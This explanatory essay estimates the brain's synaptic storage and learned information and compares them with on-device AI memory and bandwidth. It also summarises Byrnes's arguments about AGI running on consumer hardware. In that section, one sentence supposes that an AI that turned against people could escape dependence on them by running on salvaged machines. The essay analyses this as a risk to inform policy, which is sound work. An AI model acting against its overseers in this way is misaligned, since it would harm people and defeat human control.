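# The Brain's Synapses and the Memory of Phones and Laptops: How Capable Can AI on Personal Hardware Become?

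## What is being compared: synapses, parameters and memory

When most people use a chatbot, a data center computes the reply and their phone or laptop only displays it. An AI model can also run entirely on the device, without a network connection. How capable such a model can become depends on the device's hardware, and an old comparison with the human brain suggests that memory will be the limit.

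The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell, or neuron, affects another. A synapse's strength changes with learning, and most neuroscientists think that memories consist largely of such changes. If recording the state of one synapse takes one byte (eight bits, each a zero or a one), recording all of them takes 100 trillion bytes, or 100 terabytes. A high-end phone has about 12 gigabytes of working memory, so a model the size of the brain would need about 8,000 times as much.

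The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) made the same calculation in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* and got 100 terabytes. He had already estimated the brain's speed at 100 trillion instructions per second, because robot vision programs needed about 1 billion instructions per second to do the work of a human retina, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Together the two estimates gave one megabyte of memory for each million instructions per second, the usual ratio in computers, so he thought they agreed. This agreement is weak support for the memory estimate, because by his own account customers keep the ratio steady through what they choose to buy, and he guessed the figure of one byte per synapse ("lets say one byte's worth").

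Later estimates are no better supported. *Information storage in the brain*, last updated in 2020 by the research group AI Impacts, gives 10 to 100 terabytes, a range taken from the writer Forrest Wickman's report of what computational neuroscientists tend to believe. The group's *Scale of the Human Brain* puts the number of synapses at 180 to 320 trillion, which would give 180 to 320 terabytes by the same method, but AI Impacts kept the lower range because it was the common view.

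### Parameters, tokens and how a model writes

The nearest thing to a synapse's strength in an AI model is a parameter, or weight. A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and most of its parameters set how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the parameters gradually to improve the network's output. A "7 billion parameter" model is a list of 7 billion of these numbers, plus a fairly short program for using them. According to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*, about half of the parameters in a typical mid-sized language model are in feed-forward layers, which process each piece of text separately, and about 38% are in attention layers, which relate the pieces to one another.

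Those pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes. To write, a language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds.

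*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes two phases in how a language model answers a user. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all of the user's text at once. In the second, called decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time. A record of the text so far, called the key-value cache, connects the two phases. It saves the model from reprocessing all the text for each new token, and it grows with the length of the text.

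A model's parameters take up memory equal to their number multiplied by the bits used to store each one. At 32 bits each, the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, needs about half a gigabyte, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, needs 6 gigabytes. Models have since grown much larger. *DAK* (2026), a paper on spreading a model across several kinds of memory, gives the example of a 671-billion-parameter model whose parameters alone need 1.34 terabytes at 16 bits each.

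Quantization means storing each parameter in fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for example, cuts the memory to about a quarter but rounds every parameter more coarsely.

A mixture of experts is a model with many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-Next, for instance, has 80 billion parameters but activates only 3 billion at a time, according to *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026).

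### Working memory and flash storage

A phone or laptop keeps data in two places, DRAM and flash storage. DRAM is the working memory from which the processor reads running programs, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. Flash storage is larger and slower, and keeps photographs, apps and other files when the device is off. A model is normally stored in flash as a file, and when someone starts it, the device copies its parameters into DRAM.

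Ma and Patterson give approximate figures for DRAM and flash. A 16-gigabyte module of low-power DRAM delivers about 51 gigabytes per second and starts returning data within 10 to 100 nanoseconds of a request. A large flash card holds 4,096 gigabytes but delivers only 4 gigabytes per second, after a delay of tens of thousands of nanoseconds. It also delivers data in pages of 4,096 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for DRAM, so fetching a few scattered numbers wastes most of each read. Their card is much larger than the flash in a phone, but phone flash differs from DRAM in the same ways.

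Flash also wears out with repeated writing. This matters for the key-value cache, which changes with every token, but hardly for parameters, which stay fixed while a model runs.

### Four resources

A device running a model can run short of storage, bandwidth, arithmetic or energy. Too little storage stops the model from running in the ordinary way, with every parameter in working memory. Too little bandwidth only slows it down. Bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read from memory each second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that decoding uses a lot of bandwidth because the processor loads the parameters, uses them once for a single token, and must load them again for the next. Its arithmetic units are idle for much of that time.

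*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which occupies about 38 gigabytes. The processor has to read nearly all of it for every token. Apple's M4 Max, a laptop chip, reads 400 gigabytes per second, which allows 10 or 11 tokens per second. A phone with 16 gigabytes of memory could not hold the model. Even if it could, reading 51 gigabytes per second would limit it to little more than one token per second.

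More arithmetic capacity would not help in either case. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool that calculates how hardware changes affect AI workloads, varied the specifications of a graphics processor decoding with an 8-billion-parameter model for a single user. Ten percent more memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 8.8%, while ten percent more arithmetic capacity changed nothing. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but they fit the explanation that the arithmetic units are often idle during decoding. During prefill, by contrast, the processor uses each parameter on many tokens at once, so a long document can keep the arithmetic units busy before the first word of the answer appears.

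Energy is a separate limit, because a phone has a small battery and no fan. Ma and Patterson describe mobile devices as more energy-constrained than data centers.

Buying more of one resource, such as memory, does not necessarily provide more of another, such as bandwidth. NVIDIA's RTX Spark, a platform for laptops and compact desktops announced in June 2026, has 128 gigabytes of memory and roughly 300 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). At that rate, the processor can read its whole memory a little more than twice a second, so a model that filled the memory and used every parameter for every token would generate about two tokens per second. A mixture of experts needs much less bandwidth for its size because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3-Next takes up some 40 gigabytes, but its active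 parameters come to only about 1.5 gigabytes per token.

Computer buyers saw a similar imbalance in the 1980s. Moravec recalls that the first Macintosh, with an eighth of a megabyte of memory, seemed very fast, while the Mac Classic, with four megabytes and the same processor speed, was "intolerably slow". The larger memory allowed larger programs, which the processor took too long to run.

### Three assumptions in the simple argument

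The figure of 8,000 phones' worth of memory is based on the assumptions that a synapse stores about a byte, that a machine needs one parameter for every synapse, and that all the parameters must be held in working memory.

AI Impacts points out that synapses may hold more or less than a byte on average, that some appear to store nothing, that neighboring synapses are not entirely independent, and that the brain may keep some information elsewhere. Even at one bit each, 100 trillion synapses would hold 12.5 terabytes, about 1,000 times the phone's working memory.

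The idea of one parameter per synapse matters much more. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, relied on it in a February 2024 interview that Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes, calling synapses the equivalent of a language model's parameters. A house cat has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 synapses each, or 1.6 trillion synapses in all, so by that count the largest models had reached the size of a cat's brain. But LeCun was explaining why the cat was smarter, so even on this view, having as many parameters as a cat has synapses does not make a model as capable as the cat.

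Moravec was not consistent on this point either. He based his speed estimate on efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each neuron, but he counted every synapse when he estimated memory. If a program can do the work of many neurons with less arithmetic, it may also need fewer stored numbers than those neurons have synapses, though nothing guarantees this.

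A memory's storage capacity is also different from the amount of information it has learned, which is measured after ideal compression. A brain could have room for 100 terabytes and have learned far less. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, guessed in 2023 that an adult's brain holds about 10 gigabytes of learned information, and later raised his guess to 100 gigabytes. A machine that only had to store what a person has learned might need much less memory than one that had to match the brain's capacity.

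Data centers can already run a model without keeping every parameter in a graphics processor's own memory. *DAK* describes graphics processors that read part of a model over a fast link from memory attached to a neighboring processor. A phone would have to read the parameters that don't fit in its working memory from flash, which is much slower, and it is unclear how much speed a user would lose.

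### Why the answer matters

If the simple argument is right, a brain-sized model needs about 800 machines with 128 gigabytes of memory each, the amount in an RTX Spark. Such an installation would be expensive, and a government could look for it. If the argument overstates the memory needed by a factor of several thousand, one household computer might be enough.

In 2023, Byrnes estimated a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of that year could run artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI that can do new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate assumes that someone has already invented the right algorithm and spent a few years improving it. It does not cover whether today's language models could reach that level on such a machine.

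He asked mainly because the answer affects whether regulation and monitoring could prevent anyone from running a dangerous AGI, as some people hope. This is more plausible if the algorithm needs a cluster of thousands of expensive chips than if it runs on a machine that hobbyists own. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough even to train such an AI from scratch. Tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could then do it, and knowing the location of every giant data center would help a government only a little. *Is it possible to prevent AGI?* applies the 2023 estimate to a hardware ban and concludes that a government might have to limit everyone to home computers like those of about 1985 to be sure of success.

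Byrnes had other reasons too. An AI that turned against people would still depend on them if it needed a working chip industry, but much less if it could run on a few salvaged machines. Some skeptics dismiss AGI because they expect it to need an impossible amount of computing and electricity, and a low estimate would remove that objection. It would also weaken the argument that AGI should be invented soon, before the world's growing stock of chips lets it spread dangerously fast. Byrnes answered that if a gaming PC is enough to run AGI, the world already has enough chips for it to spread that fast.

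He also considered the objection that the question might not matter, because larger machines will always run stronger AI. If a gaming PC can match a human, a huge cluster can far surpass one. On this view, what matters is the balance between careful organizations with clusters and careless people with PCs, not how capable a PC is in absolute terms.

Byrnes replied that some harms depend on an AI's absolute ability. An AI that can design and release a new pandemic is dangerous even if a stronger one exists elsewhere, unless the stronger one's owners use it to protect everybody. He doubted that they would, because they might fail to coordinate, defense might be harder than attack, or they might not try. He compared this to the failure of capable people and institutions, so far, to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. That example shows that such a failure is possible, but it is weak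 evidence of how likely one would be if the defenders had powerful AI. Byrnes asked only that people give the possibility a good deal of weight.

Another objection was that the first AGIs will be so inefficient that they barely run on the largest clusters, and that people will have trustworthy AI to advise them by the time smaller machines can run AGI. Byrnes thought a startup or university group could well find the crucial algorithm on modest hardware, since far more people experiment on small machines than on large ones.

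## How many synapses the brain has and how much each can store

The usual figure of 100 trillion synapses in a human brain is an estimate that researchers scale up from small pieces of tissue. They either measure synapse density in many tiny samples from across a region and multiply the average by the region's volume, or reconstruct everything inside one small block.

### Counting by sampling

In *Stereology of Neuronal Connections* (2003), Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues sampled the neocortex of five men who had died at an average age of about 22. The neocortex is the folded outer part of the brain and makes up about 80% of its volume.

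They cut one hemisphere of each brain into slices about 7 millimeters thick, laid a transparent grid of points over each slice, and counted the points that fell on cortex. Each point stands for a known area, so the count gives the volume, which averaged 590 cubic centimeters for the whole neocortex. They then took two small blocks at random from each of four regions, stained them so that the synapses stood out, and cut them into sections 50 to 90 nanometers thick for an electron microscope.

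Tang and colleagues compared two neighboring sections of tissue and counted a synapse only if it appeared in one but not the other. This gives large and small synapses the same chance of being counted, because each ends only once in a given direction. Counting every synapse visible in a single section would overrepresent large ones, which extend through more sections. The team divided the count by the volume of tissue examined to get the density. They also corrected for the tissue having shrunk by 22% during preparation, which packs the synapses closer together.

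The result was about 280 million synapses per cubic millimeter, which works out to 165 trillion in the neocortex and about 6,900 per neuron. The totals for the five brains ranged from 130 to 193 trillion.

Tang and colleagues based these totals on an average of only 288 counted synapses per hemisphere, so each one represents more than half a trillion. They put the likely error for a single brain at about 14%. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), in which the group first published the count, attributed about two thirds of the variance among the five brains to the imprecision of the method, so the men's true totals may have differed less than the reported range. The group also used a dog, a cow and three pigs to check whether synapses disappear between death and preservation. Synapse density was 3.9% lower after a two-day delay, but the difference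 was not statistically significant.

Bente Pakkenberg and colleagues give a similar total of 150 trillion in *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003). Pakkenberg also co-wrote Tang's paper, so the two estimates are hardly independent.

### Reconstructing a cubic millimeter

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find every synapse in a single piece of cortex. Surgeons had removed the piece from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The researchers cut it into 5,019 sections averaging 34 nanometers thick, photographed each one at a resolution of 4 nanometers, and used software to align the images, trace the cells and detect the synapses. The images cover 1.05 cubic millimeters of tissue and take up 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes).

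The software detected 149.9 million synapses. People who checked a selection of nerve fibers by hand found that it had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and 35% of the inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. It had also reported some synapses that did not exist and misclassified others. After adjusting for these errors, Shapson-Coe and colleagues estimated that the sample held 152.8 million synapses, a third of them inhibitory.

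That is about 146 million per cubic millimeter, roughly half the density that Tang and colleagues found. Multiplying it by their estimate of the neocortex's volume gives 86 trillion synapses instead of 165 trillion. A single piece of one person's temporal lobe is a poor basis for a total, and the researchers could not rule out subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or the drugs used to treat it. Still, the true number could be lower or higher than 165 trillion.

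### Why published totals differ tenfold

Published estimates for the whole brain range from about 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, partly because estimates of synapse density differ. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, a computer simulation, uses 660 million synapses per cubic millimeter. Peter Huttenlocher's *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979) gives 1.1 billion for adults. In a neocortex of 590 cubic centimeters, these densities would give about 390 trillion and 650 trillion synapses. Huttenlocher's figure is less suitable for estimating a total because it covers one layer of one region and is based on the outlines of synapses in tissue sections, a method that Tang and colleagues criticize for favoring large synapses.

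Most of the measurements cover only the cortex, so the total for the whole brain has to be extrapolated. AI Impacts multiplies an estimate of 140 trillion synapses in the neocortex by 1.3 to 2.3 to get its range of 180 to 320 trillion for the whole brain. The lower factor assumes that synapses are distributed in proportion to volume, and the higher one in proportion to energy use, of which the neocortex accounts for 44%. AI Impacts knew of no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the cortex.

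Some of the highest totals come from multiplying mismatched numbers. AI Impacts found that Wikipedia in 2015 gave the brain 100 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 700 trillion synapses. But the 7,000 seems to have come from a paper about the neocortex, which has only 20 billion neurons by that paper's count, and therefore 140 trillion synapses. Other figures have no clear origin. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* lists 360 trillion, based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, but notes that this number does not appear in the paper cited for it.

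Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on how much computing power would match the brain uses the full range of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that 100 trillion is a much better guess than 1,000 trillion. He says the higher figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram and from a calculation that rounds up several numbers. He adds that the calculation treats every neuron as a pyramidal cell of the cortex, a type that has thousands of synapses.

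This last error is large because of the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain. In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the brain. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, puts 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, and the review *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. The cerebellum therefore has about four fifths of the brain's neurons, and most of these are granule cells, which have only a few synapses each. Giving every cerebellar neuron 7,000 synapses would add more than 480 trillion to the total, nearly all of which do not exist. The cerebellum also contains Purkinje cells, which have up to 200,000 synapses each, but there are far fewer of them.

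Byrnes is probably right that 1,000 trillion synapses is too high. His own figure may be somewhat low, since the sampling study found 165 trillion in the neocortex alone. A range of 100 to 300 trillion fits both that study and the reconstructed cubic millimeter.

Differences in the number of synapses between ages are much smaller than these disagreements. Huttenlocher examined 21 brains, from newborns to people of 90. Synaptic density peaked between the ages of one and two at about 50% above the adult level, fell until about 16, and then stayed constant until 72. In four people aged 74 to 90, it was 13% lower. The review *The times they are a-changin’* reports a fall of about 20% in the density of presynaptic terminals, the sending sides of synapses, in the frontal cortex of people over 60. *Aging and the human neocortex* found that the number of neurons differs by less than 10% between the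 ages of 20 and 90, and that sex makes more difference than age. A count from five young men may therefore be off by tens of percent for other people, but not by a factor of ten.

### From the size of a synapse to bits

A synapse that could only be weak or strong would store one bit. One that could take any of 16 distinguishable strengths would store four bits, because four binary digits have 16 combinations. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of strengths. Biological processes are noisy, so it is hard to determine how many strengths a real synapse can reliably have.

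Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to measure the noise in synaptic strength. A neuron sends signals along a fiber called an axon and receives them on branches called dendrites. Many excitatory synapses sit on spines, small knobs on the dendrites, and a synapse with a larger spine head is generally stronger. Sometimes one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have then received the same signals and share the receiving neuron's history. If learning set strength precisely, their spine heads should be the same size, so any difference shows how imprecise the process is.

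The researchers found 17 usable pairs of this kind in three adult rats, using electron-microscope reconstructions of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. In the typical pair, the standard deviation of the two volumes was only 8.3% of their mean, and small spines matched as closely as large ones. Spines that shared an axon but were on different dendrites matched no better than chance, with a standard deviation of 39% of the mean. Seventeen pairs is a small sample, but the researchers calculated that 17 random pairs would match this closely only once in 5,000 draws.

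Spine heads in the tissue ranged in volume by a factor of 60. The next step was to work out how many distinct sizes fit into that range. Bartol and colleagues treated two neighboring sizes as distinct if an ideal observer could assign a spine to the right one 69% of the time, a common threshold in experiments on perception. With a variation of 8.3%, each size then has to be about 17% larger than the one below it. The number of 17% steps in a 60-fold range is

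N = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26.3

where 1.015 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that takes in 69% of a bell curve. The base-2 logarithm of 26.3 is 4.7, so each synapse could store about 4.7 bits.

The choice of threshold makes little difference. Requiring the observer to be right 76% of the time leaves 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sizes, so even halving the number of sizes would remove only one bit.

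A later study by some of the same researchers used information theory, which accounts for how often each synapse size occurs as well as how many sizes there are. The Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024) reports that they divided synapses into 24 strength categories and calculated that each synapse can store between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. The upper figure is what 24 equally common categories would give, and unequal use would lower it. The range is close to the earlier estimate of 4.7 bits, which shows that the result does not depend much on the method of calculation. Both studies used rat hippocampus, so their agreement is little evidence about other brain regions or species.

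Other researchers have proposed lower numbers. The Open Philanthropy report lists estimates of 0.25 bits, 1 bit and 3 to 5 bits per synapse, and one theoretical paper that allows for as few as two distinguishable strengths. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) studied model synapses with a limited number of strengths, in which new memories automatically overwrite old ones. With realistic numbers of synapses per neuron, these synapses still stored about as much as ones whose strength could vary continuously and without limit.

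### The total in bytes

At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses could store 470 trillion bits, or about 59 terabytes at eight bits per byte. That is roughly 4,900 times a high-end phone's working memory, instead of 8,000 times. The table shows how the total depends on the number of synapses and the bits stored in each.

| Synapses | 1 bit each | 4.7 bits each | 8 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion (usual round figure) | 12.5 TB | 59 TB | 100 TB |
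| 165 trillion (neocortex, by sampling) | 21 TB | 97 TB | 165 TB |
| 320 trillion (high estimate for the whole brain) | 40 TB | 188 TB | 320 TB |
| 1,000 trillion (highest common figure) | 125 TB | 588 TB | 1,000 TB |

All of these are capacities, not amounts of learned information.

The 59-terabyte figure falls within the range of 10 to 100 terabytes that AI Impacts gives. That range comes from Forrest Wickman, who also found individual guesses from 1 terabyte to 2.5 petabytes.

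In a 2016 press release from the Salk Institute, Terrence Sejnowski, one of Bartol's co-authors, gave a much larger number, saying that the new measurements raised conservative estimates tenfold, to "at least a petabyte". At 4.7 bits per synapse, storing a petabyte would take 1,700 trillion synapses, about ten times as many as Tang and colleagues found in the neocortex. With 100 trillion synapses, each would have to store 80 bits.

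The factor of ten may come from the number of sizes. According to Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, researchers had previously distinguished only small, medium and large synapses, and 26 sizes is nearly nine times as many. But three sizes already store 1.6 bits, so 26 sizes store only about three times as much information. The Salk Institute's magazine article *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* compares the 4.7 bits with an earlier estimate of one to two bits, also less than a fivefold increase. And if the "conservative estimate" was the familiar 100 terabytes, it already allowed eight bits per synapse, so the new measurement should have lowered it. Bartol was more cautious than the press release, telling Scientific American that "we are still a long way off" from a precise measurement of the whole brain's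 capacity.

### What the 59 terabytes leave out

The figure applies a measurement from rat hippocampus to the whole human brain. Bartol and colleagues note that spines sharing an axon and a dendrite are also similar in size in mouse cortex, which is one sign that the measurement may hold more widely. But human tissue differs from rodent tissue. According to *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*, mouse cortex has about a billion synapses per cubic millimeter, which is around seven times the density in the reconstructed human sample. A recent review, *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, reports that synapses in one layer of the human temporal lobe store more neurotransmitter on their sending sides than synapses in other species.

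Such differences would have to be large to change the total much. If human synapses varied in size by a factor of 120 instead of 60, the same formula would give 4.9 bits. If their sizes were twice as imprecise, it would give 3.8 bits.

Using size as a stand-in for strength is a more serious weakness. Spine size tracks several features that determine strength, such as the area of the receiving surface and the number of neurotransmitter packets ready for release. But Bartol and colleagues note that when other researchers measured how reliably paired synapses in the neocortex release neurotransmitter, the results varied about ten times as much as spine size did. If strength were ten times as imprecise as size, the formula would give only about four levels, or two bits. Some of the extra variability may come from measurement error or from differences between the two brain regions.

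Even a synapse whose strength is set precisely transmits unreliably, because many of the signals that arrive at it release no neurotransmitter. Bartol and colleagues calculated that averaging out this randomness to within 8.3% takes about 1,300 signals if one in ten succeeds, and about 145 if half succeed. The brain therefore cannot read all 4.7 bits from a synapse with a single signal.

The measurement also covers only excitatory synapses on spines, while about a third of the synapses in the human sample were inhibitory. But synapses may also store information outside the spine head. The width of the spine's neck matched closely within pairs too, and was largely unrelated to the size of the head. If neck width affects how a synapse works, each synapse could store more than 4.7 bits.

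Multiplying by the number of synapses assumes that each one stores something different. Matched pairs are an exception, because two synapses that always end up the same size store only one value between them. Such exact duplicates are probably too rare to matter much, since Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that most connections between neurons are weak and that connections of up to 50 synapses are rare. Looser correlations among synapses with similar histories could be much more common, and they would reduce the total by an unknown amount.

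The brain may also store information in which neurons connect to which. Nowinski estimated the computer memory needed to record this wiring. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, which he rounds up to five bytes. With a few more bytes to identify the points of contact, each synapse takes at least 9 bytes, and up to 46 if the record includes positions and sizes. At 9 bytes each, 100 trillion synapses would need 900 terabytes, which is close to the petabyte in the Salk press release, although the two estimates are derived differently.

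Most of that record would not be memory in the ordinary sense, because an axon can only connect to neurons within its reach, and growth determines many connections before any learning. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity*, by Knoblauch and colleagues, counts only the choice among the places where a new synapse could grow. If there were 1,000 such places, the choice could store about 10 bits, still twice as much as the synapse's strength. Knoblauch and colleagues stress that these are upper limits for an ideal observer who can inspect every synapse directly. A brain must retrieve memories through the firing of neurons and may recover much less.

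Some neuroscientists think that the brain stores part of what it learns outside its synapses, for example in which genes a neuron has switched on. Byrnes mostly sides with those who think learning is stored in synapses, but he describes the question as controversial among neuroscientists. If cells do store memories in this way, the brain can hold more than its synapses alone can.

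## How much information a person has learned

A one-terabyte disk can hold a trillion bytes, but a one-page letter stored on it takes up only about 2,000. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so ideal compression would shrink the letter to about 250 bytes. The brain's 59 terabytes are like the size of the disk, and what a person has learned is like the compressed letter.

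Byrnes gives a similar example from AI. A language model that starts with 100 billion random parameters and is trained on a single token could store a lot of information but has learned almost nothing. Counting synapses therefore gives only an upper limit on what a brain has learned. A better estimate has to start from what people remember, know or can do.

### Landauer's two bits per second

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used people's performance on memory tests to estimate how much information they had learned. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that he treated memory as a telephone line carrying information from the past to the future, and compared what went in with what came out. John von Neumann had earlier arrived at 10^20 bits by adding up all the nerve impulses in a brain over a lifetime, but most of those impulses leave no memory.

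Landauer used his own experiments and other people's. Volunteers read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. After a delay of minutes to days, they answered questions about the material, often true/false or multiple choice. In many cases a second group took the test without having seen the material, and Landauer counted only the difference between the two groups' scores as memory. He converted the result to bits and divided it by the time spent studying. The rate was close to two bits per second for every kind of material.

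Multiple-choice questions can measure learning that a recall test would miss, because people recognize much more than they can recall unaided. The memory researcher Robert Stickgold told Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?* that people who have seen a list of 100 words can later pick them out from 100 new ones with about 90% accuracy.

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes one way Landauer converted scores to bits. The method assumes that memory stores each picture as a random code. If the codes are short, a new picture will often share its code with an old one, and the viewer will wrongly recognize it. The rate of these mistakes therefore indicates how long the codes are. Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per item, and a large experiment by Brady and colleagues in 2008 gave 13.8.

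Learning two bits per second for 16 hours a day over 70 years comes to 2.9 billion bits, or about 370 megabytes. Landauer also considered how fast people forget, and his estimates were all around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle thinks the figure is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

The experiments measured only people's memory of the material being tested. Someone who studied a list of words may also have remembered the experimenter's face or the room, but that would not have raised their score. Merkle notes that Landauer also did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. When Hunter challenged the estimate in 1988, Landauer titled his reply *An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities*.

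### What a speaker of English has to learn

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated one part of what people know, their native language. For each aspect of English, they compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning:

information learned = uncertainty before − uncertainty after

A learner who starts with four equally likely possibilities and ends up certain of one has learned two bits.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) assumed that an adult knows about 50 speech sounds, at 15 bits each, and about 40,000 words and idioms. Learning what a word sounds like takes about 10 bits, because the sounds of English follow patterns that make each word partly predictable. Learning roughly how common it is takes about two bits. To estimate this last figure, they asked 251 people online which of two words was more common. People were right 76.6% of the time, about what would be expected if they sorted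 words into four levels of frequency, which takes two bits.

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that learning grammar takes surprisingly little information. They used 111 textbook sentences meant to cover the main constructions of English and calculated how many ways the words in each could be grouped. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so identifying the right one takes 14 bits. The total for all 111 sentences was 697 bits, fewer than they assigned to the meanings of three words.

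Meanings make up 96% of the total. Mollica and Piantadosi modeled all possible meanings as a space with 300 dimensions, in which each word covers a small region. A child who learns "accordion" finds out where its region is, though perhaps not whether it includes concertinas. The researchers measured the distances between words in the WordNet database and concluded that learning a word's meaning takes about one bit per dimension, or 300 bits per word. For 40,000 words, that makes 12 million bits.

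The total is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.6 megabytes, with a range of 0.1 to 5 megabytes. It is very uncertain because, as the paper acknowledges, there is no accepted theory of what a meaning consists of. The formula for meanings also counts only half the logarithm of the ratio between the widths of the two regions, which seems to be a mistake. Counting all of it would double the total to about 3 megabytes, still within the paper's range.

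Even 5 megabytes is only 4% of Landauer's estimate. The 1.6-megabyte figure is a rough minimum for one kind of knowledge, and it leaves out almost everything that people use language to talk about. A person who knows what "Paris" refers to may also know its streets, its history and what happened on a visit there, none of which is counted.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how fast people process information when they perceive, think and act. Zheng and Meister worked out how many different things a person could have done in a given time, took the base-2 logarithm and divided by the time. A fast typist, for example, copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters per second, which is 10 bits per second at one bit per character. Typists slow down sharply when copying random characters, which suggests that they are limited by the amount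 of information rather than the speed of their fingers.

Feats of memory give similar rates. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the champion took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. The record holder for memorizing a shuffled deck of cards took in 226 bits in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. A contestant memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second. Zheng and Meister also list activities with higher rates, including reading, at 28 to 45 bits per second, and recognizing objects, at 30 to 50.

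"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" estimates an upper limit on what a person can learn by assuming 100 years of continuous learning without sleep. At 10 bits per second, this gives about 30 billion bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. The paper describes this as the pace of a champion at memorizing cards, but the champion's 17.7 bits per second would give about 7 gigabytes. At 50 bits per second, the total would be about 20 gigabytes.

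The 4-gigabyte limit is higher than the amount of information people retain from these tasks, because they forget most of what they process. A typist may remember almost nothing of a page an hour after copying it. But the figure limits everything a person stores only if all of it passes through the kind of attention that these tasks measure. The card champion's score, for example, counts only the order of the cards, not anything else the champion remembered. The 4 gigabytes are therefore good evidence about how much people can deliberately take in and reproduce, but weaker evidence about how much else they store.

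### Byrnes's comparison with a language model

Byrnes reached his estimate of 10 gigabytes by comparing the brain with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each. He guessed that compression could reduce this to 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that the model would still contain 100 times as much information as any person has about things like vocabulary, grammar, celebrities and insects. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about one gigabyte, or roughly 10^10 bits.

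He judged from brain scans and studies of brain injuries that the areas storing such knowledge make up about a tenth of the cortex. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. With 100 trillion synapses, that is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

The factor of 100 is the weakest step in Byrnes's method. There is good evidence that language models have learned more facts than most people. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) cites an analysis of reading times in which language models predicted proper names such as Tupelo, which require specific factual knowledge, much better than human readers did. The difference was greater for larger models. But this doesn't show whether the factor is 10, 100 or 1,000. If it is 10, Byrnes's method gives 100 gigabytes. If a person has learned as much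 as GPT-3, the method gives a terabyte, which is still only a sixtieth of the brain's capacity.

According to Byrnes, Jacob Cannell, who has written about the computing needs of brain-like AI, found it implausible that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much linguistic information as a person, since people are more capable. Byrnes replied that people's main advantage is in working out how to do things they don't yet know how to do, and that this depends more on how they learn than on how much they have stored. Another reader objected that the estimate assumes its conclusion, because it takes for granted that a 2022 language model already stored everything human-level language requires. This objection is harder to answer, because the comparison leaves out any kinds of knowledge that the language areas may hold but GPT-3 lacked.

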